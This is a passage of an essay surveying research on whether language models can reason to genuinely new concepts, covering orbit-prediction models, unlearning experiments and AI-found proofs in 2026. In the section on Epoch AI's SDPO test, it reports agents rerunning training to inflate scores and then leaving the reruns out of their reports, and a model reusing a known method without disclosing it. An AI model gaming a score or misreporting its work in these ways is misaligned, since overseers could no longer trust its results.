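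Greenblatt raised Gemini's accuracy on two-step questions from 46% to 60% by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they let the model do more computation before it replies. Gemini's developer provides no way to switch reasoning off, so Greenblatt warns of a small chance that the model was sometimes reasoning in hidden text.

Size alone may not explain the improvement. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled which invented people appeared in two-step contexts during pre-training. The models could answer new two-step questions about people who had appeared in those contexts, but never about people who had appeared only in single facts, even when they recalled 97% of the single facts correctly. Chemical elements and Nobel laureates appear in many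 kinds of text that connect facts about them, which may be why models could answer Greenblatt's questions at all.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50% on a question about people's birth years that the researchers call arguably the simplest two-step question. Most of the smaller models were close to guessing, although every model answered the one-step version almost perfectly. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

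These results suggest that silent inference is unlikely to produce new ideas in a model trained on the ancient corpus. The corpus is about 5,000 times smaller than a trillion tokens, and the model would have to combine texts that no author had combined. Written reasoning is much more promising, because a model that has written out both facts can usually combine them. But it first has to recall the right two facts. Although a question about Russ's spouse indicates which facts to recall, a question about what every procedure has in common doesn't mention Euclid or Pāṇini.

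### From orbits to a law of gravity

The experiments so far tested whether models could combine or identify things. A harder test is whether a model that predicts well has found the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose the most famous case. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force of gravity:

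F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers generated 10 million sequences of simulated planetary motion (20 billion tokens) and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It predicted these almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet instead. If the model had been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces correctly.

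The model's force predictions were badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers on the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different law for each sample, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five formulas did not include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

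The test may have been slightly unfair, since a small planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. The coordinates may therefore have contained very little information about the strength of the force on each planet. That would excuse errors about mass, but not the missing distance, which the model could have calculated from the coordinates of the planet and the sun.

Zhang Jiaxin reported in September 2026 that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, had done such a study that July. The article probably has the wrong year, since its description matches this paper, which came out in July 2025. Zhang also reported that Mullainathan wants people to judge scientific AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

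An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that models instead learn enough to predict the next legal move and lose some of the other information about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves, then fine-tuned one to draw the board. It often drew the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. This supports the earlier suspicion that pre-training does little to make a model form a concept that would not improve its predictions.

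Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the model failed because of how its designers had set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had learned this only roughly, which left it hardly able to calculate distances.

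The first of the researchers' three changes was to give the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs. With this change alone, long predictions were unstable, because small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. The second change was to add random errors to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its own mistakes. With both changes, the model predicted orbits well but still did not use forces. It seemed to fit an ellipse to the 100 positions in its input, as Kepler might have done, and continue the curve.

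The third change was to let the model see only the last two positions. The reason is in Newton's mechanics. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

Two positions supply everything in this formula except the acceleration, which depends on gravity, so a model given only two positions has to work out the acceleration from where the planet is. Liu and colleagues found that they could read the force from such a model's internal activity almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the model was given 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the shape of the ellipse.

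This is good evidence against the claim that such networks cannot learn a law like Newton's, but weaker evidence that a model would find one unaided. The researchers gave the model two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs two, and they looked for force inside the network because they knew what force was. They acknowledge the second point, and also that the network does not output an equation. Their task was also easier, with one planet at a time and the same sun in every system. The model that saw 100 positions made better predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen that Keplerian model.

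The orbit studies come closest of these experiments to testing whether a model can introduce a concept, since nobody gave the models the idea of force. But to introduce the concept, a model would need more than an internal quantity that matches force. It would also have to define that quantity and put it to new uses, such as explaining the tides.

Liu and colleagues' third change also has a counterpart in Turing's paper. Turing reached a general definition by supposing that the person at the desk can see only a few squares at once, and the orbit model learned forces once its input was limited to two positions. Restricting what a learner can see may help it find local rules instead of fitting whole patterns. A developer could impose such a limit on a model that practises ancient calculations, but would then be contributing one of Turing's main ideas.

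### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers can also take a task that a model does well and change one of its rules. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One was addition in base 9, in which the places stand for 1, 9, 81 and so on. The sum 45 + 38 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 is thirteen, or one nine and four left over. Other tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero.

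GPT-4 did clearly worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. Wu and colleagues also asked it simple questions to check whether it understood each change. They concluded that the models had some general ability but relied heavily on procedures specific to the usual conditions.

A drop in accuracy does not by itself show whether a model is recombining examples or reasoning. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, because they have practised carrying in base 10. A dispute over letter puzzles shows how raw scores can mislead. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found in 2024 that GPT models did much worse than people at completing patterns in a shuffled alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the unfamiliar order. When GPT-4 could write and run a program to do the counting, it performed about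 as well as people.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, before long chains of thought became normal, so their scores are weak evidence about present systems. The method is still useful. It measures whether a model can apply a concept when conditions change, as in the earlier test with a scribe limited to ten squares, but not whether the model could have come up with the concept.

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues asked in the title of a better-known 2025 paper whether chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage". They trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns RAIN into ENVA. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns ENVA into NVAE. The models learned to write out the intermediate string before giving the final one.

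The models were right essentially every time on problems like those in training. Their accuracy fell almost to zero on a combination of the two operations that was missing from their training, even when the training had included the other combinations. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. A little further training on the new kind of problem quickly fixed the failure. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

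That is a fair description of these models, but extending it to language models in general is a large step. Someone who had seen only four-letter strings and three ways of combining two operations would have little evidence that combining operations was a general idea. A large model has been trained on text about thousands of kinds of procedures, performed on objects of many lengths. Many tasks that look new to a person are therefore well within its training distribution, which also makes it hard to tell where that distribution ends.

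The result may apply better to the most literal version of the thought experiment, in which a model is trained only on surviving ancient text. That model would also be very small, and its training data would contain few worked calculations, most of them alike. It might well learn to multiply by the method in the *Sunzi Suanjing* but fail on a number with one more digit than the examples.

### What training on checked answers adds

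If pre-training leaves a model with narrow procedures, post-training might widen them. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that training on checked answers mostly does not. They compared trained models with their base models by giving both many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

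1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance on every problem in a set. Training raises the chance to 90% on six problems in ten, but lowers it to zero on the others. These invented figures give the following results:

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern, in a milder form, across several models and subjects. The trained models solved many more problems than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. The base models could also solve, at least occasionally, nearly every problem their trained versions could. They concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of solutions they generated.

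A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions and found valid ones among them, so luck doesn't explain all of the correct answers. But it probably makes the base models' scores somewhat too high at very large numbers of attempts.

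Other studies found that training could extend the range of problems a model could solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for far longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that its base model had failed on in every attempt. The gains depended strongly on the type of task. Perhaps the training in Yue and colleagues' comparison was too short or too narrow to produce them.

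The clearest evidence comes from experiments with invented functions. Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), taught a model a set of operations on strings, each with a meaningless name. They then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that applied one function to the result of another. Afterwards it did better on chains of three or more functions, longer than any it had practised. Rewarding it only for single functions did not have this effect, and neither did training it on correct solutions to the same two-function problems.

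This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Wang, Li and colleagues that practice on single operations was enough. The two teams used different models and tasks. If Wang's models already tended to work through a problem one operation at a time, they would have needed only to perform each operation more reliably, while Yuan's may first have had to learn to chain operations together. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

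Yuan's result contradicts a strong form of the recombination objection, since the model learned a general skill of composition and not just particular pairs. But the researchers had taught it every function it composed. Chaining Euclid's and Pāṇini's procedures, at any length, would likewise produce another procedure, not a definition of what a procedure is. Yuan's functions also took only strings of letters as input, not other functions, so the training included nothing like the universal machine.

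Researchers can reward a system for introducing a concept, but they have to score something other than its answer. DreamCoder, published by Kevin Ellis and colleagues in 2021, does this for short programs. It solves a set of problems using a few basic operations, then looks for pieces that recur in its solutions. If naming a piece makes the solutions shorter in total, even after counting the length of the new definition, the system adds the piece to its library and uses it on later problems. Starting from simple operations on lists, it built the functions programmers call "map", which applies an operation to every item in a list, and "fold", which combines all the items into one.

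DreamCoder is not a language model, and its designers gave it a programming language that could already express every procedure it would need. A 5th-century model would have to devise that language first. But DreamCoder's scoring rule does not contain the concepts it is meant to produce, so a tester could apply it to ancient worked examples without revealing Turing's definition. A general notation for instructions would improve the score if it shortened enough of them.

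## Discoveries withheld from modern models

Testers can take a real discovery, make sure that a strong modern model has not seen it, and ask the model to infer it. This avoids two drawbacks of other tests, since a model trained only on ancient text would be weak and most controlled experiments use artificial problems. The discovery may be newer than the model's knowledge cutoff or still unpublished. Testers can also try to delete an old discovery from a model that has learned it.

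The model keeps everything else it knows. This is useful, but it makes success harder to interpret, because the rest of the training corpus may contain most of the answer. The testers also have to ask for the discovery, so they normally supply the question. A success would therefore resemble one at level 2 or above in the Turing machine test's protocol, not at level 0, where the model must also find the question.

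### Connections hidden in the literature

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published papers can together imply something nobody has noticed. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers contract until the fingers turn white. Some papers reported that patients tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets (the cells that form clots) and vessels that contract too readily. Other papers reported that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky and relaxes the vessels. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but did not help the others.

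In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues ran a program on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. The program gave each word a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for words that appeared in similar contexts. The researchers then looked for materials whose lists were close to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that can turn heat into electricity. Many of the closest materials had never appeared in an abstract about thermoelectrics.

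To check these suggestions, the researchers repeated the exercise using only abstracts published up to a cutoff year, for a series of cutoffs starting in 2001. In the five years after each cutoff, scientists studied the top 50 suggestions as thermoelectrics about eight times as often as materials picked at random. When the random picks excluded metals, which rarely make good thermoelectrics, the ratio fell to about three. The check shows that the program could predict which materials scientists would study, but not necessarily which ones would work.

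Both discoveries could come from recombination. A program can match the phrase "blood viscosity" in two papers, or compare two lists of numbers, without working out anything about blood or heat. Swanson understood what he was reading, but he later helped write software that searches for shared terms automatically. The results were still new knowledge, because the literature contained evidence for the claims but no author had made them. The fish oil trial then added information that no paper contained.

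This method ranks words to find missing links between things that already have names. Run on a 5th-century corpus, it might connect Euclid's procedures with Pāṇini's, but it could not suggest the Turing machine, because the corpus would have no word for it.

### A training method the models had not seen

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the task was to invent a withheld method for training language models, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Ordinary training on checked answers uses only whether each attempt succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a failed attempt often comes with an explanation, such as a program's error message. In SDPO, the model rereads its attempt with the message in view, and training moves its original predictions towards the ones it makes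 with the message. The model can then learn which parts of the attempt were wrong without a stronger model to teach it.

Epoch asked two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from luck, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

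Both models benefited from luck because they reran almost identical training several times and kept the best results. If ten identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. The models' working shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It barely mentioned the reruns in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

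While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models could no longer be used to test whether a model would invent the method, but they could be used to test whether knowing it was enough to match the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it did not say so, although it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

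This makes the 15% hard to interpret. If a model that knows the method still falls short, part of the difficulty must be in making the method work rather than thinking of it. A fairer measure of invention would compare the same model's scores with and without the paper. Success would also have shown less than inventing the Turing machine would, because SDPO adapts an older technique in which one model learns from another's predictions.

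Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found no fundamentally new methods in any run of a related test of agents (models that work through a task on their own, using tools). In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on code that other people had submitted, so the company cut off their internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and ran experiments, but the best results used components similar to those in the existing literature.

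### Research without a score to improve

Epoch's models had a number to raise, but in much research nobody can say in advance what a good answer would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions of this kind, taken from papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that analyses tables of data could detect that new data differ from its usual data.

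The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both rejection scores.

The reviewers noted that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to the reviewers' own initial approaches, and the agents handled all the programming and experiments without help. But they dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, found that they failed, and concluded that nothing of that type could work.

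The agents also made poor use of criticism. Another copy of the model reviewed their drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. The model might have rejected good papers as well, so these reviews do not show that it was a good judge.

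This kind of failure would matter for discovering the Turing machine. An agent that gave up so easily might have abandoned the lambda calculus while subtracting 1 in it still seemed impossible. A model trained on 5th-century text might likewise start on a promising definition, then abandon it after failing to make one of Euclid's methods fit.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The study included only two papers and no people working under the same six-day limit, so it cannot measure how far the agents fell short of human researchers. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with stronger models.

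### The case of the borrowed tails

The best-known and most disputed success with a withheld discovery came from Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025. The system uses several agents built on Google's Gemini model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, biologists at Imperial College London, tried it on a question that had taken their group years to answer. They had not yet published the answer.

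The question was about phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage stores its DNA in a head called a capsid, and many phages have a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. Some pieces of DNA in bacteria, called PICIs, spread by using parts of phages. One type, the cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids but no tails. The biologists had found the same cf-PICIs in very different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage tail usually attaches to only a few species.

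The group's experiments had shown that the capsids can leave the cell without tails and join tails from phages that infect other species. A cf-PICI can therefore enter any bacteria that the tail fits. After two days, the co-scientist returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs spread by interacting with the tails of many different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

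In March 2025, Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that the biologists had given the system a paper they had published in 2023. Its title already said that this family of PICIs steals phage tails to spread. At the time, the group thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell, which later experiments disproved. Le Page suggested that the system might have found the answer because it missed this assumption, which had held the biologists back. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had already been published but said the system had put them together.

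The biologists' question also contained a clue. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) records that they asked why cf-PICIs, "but not other types of PICIs or satellites", are easy to find in different species. The "cf" stands for "capsid-forming", so the question pointed to the capsid. The 2023 paper had already reported that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, and the remaining step was to suppose that one capsid can fit many tails.

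That step was still valuable, and experts had taken a long time to make it, but it is only modest evidence of reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five hypotheses produced by recombining the supplied material would involve tails from other species' phages. A list of five would then include at least one such hypothesis about 67% of the time, and one would come first 20% of the time. Even if a system that reasoned would always rank the right answer first, seeing it ranked first would be only five times as likely from reasoning as from recombination.

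The system did more than repeat the 2023 paper. Another of its hypotheses, printed in the same article, proposed that cf-PICIs travel partly in small bubbles that bacteria shed from their outer membranes. This shows some range, but also that the system could write a plausible explanation for more than one mechanism. The biologists could have learned more by changing a premise, such as by telling the system that capsids and tails can join only inside an infected cell. If the system had reasoned its way to its original answer, it should then have revised that answer. The biologists could also have asked the question again without the 2023 paper.

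Penadés and Costa co-wrote Google's article on the system, so they were not entirely independent judges. Their experiments do confirm that the hypothesis was right, but how much of it came from the co-scientist is still disputed. On the evidence so far, the hypothesis resembles Swanson's about fish oil more than the introduction of a new concept.

### Deleting a discovery

Recent discoveries are useful for these tests only until they appear in the training data of newer models. Robert Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using old ones instead. The tester would choose a theorem or algorithm, change the model's weights to remove it, and ask the model to derive it again from more basic knowledge. Researchers call this removal unlearning and usually do it to protect privacy or remove dangerous information.

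If researchers delete only a theorem's statement, a model could rebuild it from a paraphrase or a closely related result. Yang therefore wants to delete the theorem's "forget-closure", which includes its proofs, its paraphrases, the intermediate results that imply it and any chains of facts from which the model could reconstruct it. A formal proof checker such as Lean would then test whether the model had proved the theorem.

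Taken literally, this definition removes too much. A model could reconstruct a theorem from its axioms, so the definition would remove the axioms too, leaving nothing to derive the theorem from. The tester must therefore decide which facts give the answer away and which are a fair starting point, and the result will depend heavily on that decision.

Yang did not test this idea, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues did in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), using 20 well-known algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained the model on questions about it and rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They then gave the model a programming problem that needed the algorithm, with a time limit that ruled out slower methods. The model could run code and revise its answer after each failure.

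Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models without hints, although two of the models could solve almost all the problems before the deletion. The table shows how often the largest model, Gemma-4-12B, recovered each of four algorithms.

| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest routes through a network | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
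| Euclid | Finds the largest number that divides two others | 37.5% | 40.6% | 67.2% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finds a word in a text without rechecking letters | 0.0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen | Multiplies grids of numbers with fewer multiplications | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The last two rows suggest that the model could carry out an idea it could not find. In a separate comparison with one of the smaller models, comments on failed attempts from a stronger model raised the average recovery rate from 20.5% to 36.6%, but the smaller model still recovered only half of the algorithms. The feedback made it more reliable at recovering algorithms it could already find, but did not help it find others.

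Zhao and colleagues treat these recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because any knowledge that survived the deletion would have helped. Some clearly did survive, since 26% of Gemma's answers to later questions about Dijkstra's algorithm still revealed something about it. Another model revealed nothing about Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, but recovered it in 96% of trials. That could be a real rediscovery of a simple idea. But the deletion training covered only questions about the algorithm, not programming problems, so the model may have kept the ability to code it after losing the ability to describe it.

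Deletion can also damage a model's reasoning, so the recovery rates are not an upper limit. Removing one algorithm lowered Gemma's score on AIME mathematics problems from 82% to 46%, and removing another lowered it to 53%. Gemma then failed to recover either algorithm without hints, perhaps partly because its reasoning had become worse. One of the smaller models also failed, even though it kept nearly all of its mathematical ability after the same deletions, so damaged reasoning is probably not the whole explanation. A model trained to avoid mentioning an algorithm might also work it out but avoid writing it down.

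In another experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged and only stopped the models from writing the algorithms' names. This lowered the average success rate across four models by 23 percentage points. The models' original success apparently came partly from using the names to recall the solutions. Blocking the names might also have made the problems harder to reason about, though the models still performed well on other reasoning tests.

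The surest check would be to retrain the model from scratch without the deleted material, but this would be very expensive for a large model. Unlearning is cheaper, but Yang notes that a little extra training or the right prompt can often bring the deleted knowledge back. For a privacy researcher, any recovery is a failure. In a test of discovery, recovery is a success only if the model reasons its way to the knowledge instead of remembering it, and both routes can produce exactly the same program.

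Deleting the Turing machine from a modern model would be far harder than deleting Strassen's algorithm. Its forget-closure would include Church's and Post's definitions, undecidability, programming languages and nearly everything people have written about computers. Even a recipe website may mention an algorithm or an app. Training a new model on text from before 1936 would probably be simpler than removing all of that.

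## New mathematics found by models

Testers who withhold a known discovery from a model can't be completely sure that it hasn't seen the answer. Open problems in mathematics largely remove that doubt, because a proof that nobody has written can't be in the training data. In 2026 models settled hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous. The amount of human help ranged from a great deal to hardly any.

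### What a checked proof shows

For a solution to count as new mathematics, the problem has to be open. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had only found answers already on the internet.

A new proof is also much easier to judge than a new hypothesis about phages, especially if it is written in Lean, where a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about such a proof: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. A person has to check the first. For example, if the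 code defined a prime as a number that is both even and odd, any claim about all primes could be proved, because there would be no primes.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that, as of November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several results without one had failed. This was true even though Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1. However, Lean checks only the formal proof, and Torres describes a paper showing that the Lean proof OpenAI released for its result on fluid flow does not match the written proof.

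Each step in a valid formal proof depends on the content of earlier steps, as reasoning requires. A model that only joined familiar phrases would almost never produce thousands of valid steps in a row. But a model can propose steps and use Lean, a proof checker, to reject the invalid ones, in which case the proof's validity is partly due to the checker.

### Three rules about switches

In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. *OpenAI Uses AI to Refute a Foundational Hypothesis of Computer Science* (Xu Yue, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, explains the hypothesis with a puzzle. Given a row of switches and a list of rules, the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each rule names three switches and a position for each,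 and at least one of the three must be in its named position.

Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods had reduced this to about 1.3ⁿ, so each extra switch still multiplied the work by about 1.3. The hypothesis was that no method could get this multiplier below some fixed number above 1. For any multiplier c above 1, however close to 1, the new algorithms take fewer than cⁿ steps on large enough puzzles.

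Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The result has no practical use as it stands, but it removes the basis for many proofs that other problems are hard.

Anthropic's paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper cites 92 earlier works, including three about octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the 1840s, so the model seems to have drawn on some distant parts of mathematics.

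OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and release its version. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refuted. According to Xu, Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team wrote a clearer one before the release. The algorithm came from the model, while people provided the question and the explanation.

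### Cheap roads and crowded points

The division of work was similar for an algorithm that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November. It solves the minimum spanning tree problem, which includes finding the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns, given the cost of each possible road. Computer scientists already had a method that makes random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. The best method without random choices took longer by a factor that grows so slowly that it never passes 4 for any network people could build. The new algorithm removes that factor without using random choices.

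In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers as saying that AI produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

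This run of results began in May, when an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points, among n points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point has at most four neighbours at that distance. With spacing 1/5 it can have twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows eight slanting steps of length 1 as well as the four straight ones. Finer grids allow even more. The model found a different kind of arrangement that has more of these pairs than the grids do. *An AI disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years* recounts that mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids.

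Anthropic employees soon reported that their Claude Mythos model could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, separate copies of the model each tried the problem, one copy summarised their approaches, and further copies worked from the summary. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, which is good evidence that it wasn't copying the published solution. But the people running it already knew that the conjecture was false, and if they told the model, that was a large hint.

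### The Riemann hypothesis

People did much more of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how many prime numbers there are. In Aaronson's version, the number of primes up to n is close to what it would be if each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, and the error is never much larger than √n. For n = 1,000,000, this predicts about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the error is 129, well below √n, which is 1,000.

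Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude. The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related problem. Stepanov used the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even when each repeated zero is counted as many times as it repeats. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros therefore give much lower limits than single ones. The idea of a repeated zero comes from calculus, and it is hard to find anything similar among whole numbers.

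*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had been combining two different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Alpöge and Claude then searched chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, for a substitute for repeated zeros. Claude suggested using a chain of √X links for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from a result by OpenAI's models on 6 October to the full proof on 16 November.

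Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked all 175,187 files and confirmed the result with a second, independently written checker. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof with the help of several models. The 265-page draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in more familiar terms but does not yet prove them.

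The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, disagrees. It borrows a comparison with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, and says that Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf. The blogger later accepted a reader's criticism that this makes the achievement sound too passive. The hard part is finding the right book, as it is with the program that writes out every possible string.

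### New concepts or new arguments

A model could prove a famous theorem without introducing a concept, by finding a long path through notions that people already had.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, takes roughly that view of the November proof. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. He stresses Alpöge's guidance and the model's reliance on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people have written in Lean. He also calls the 250,000 pages of the written version "hardly elegant". That last criticism was soon out of date, because three days later there was a version with only 76,000 lines of Lean, which Rubinstein also checked. The other criticisms still stand, though two days was very little time for anyone to find a new concept in 17 million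 lines.

In March, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said that people prize problems like this one because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Williams (2026) quotes this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A new connection therefore seems more likely than a new type of mathematics, and the use of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros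 may be that connection. The expectation may also have been wrong, and the problem may have needed only known methods, taken much further than people could take them.

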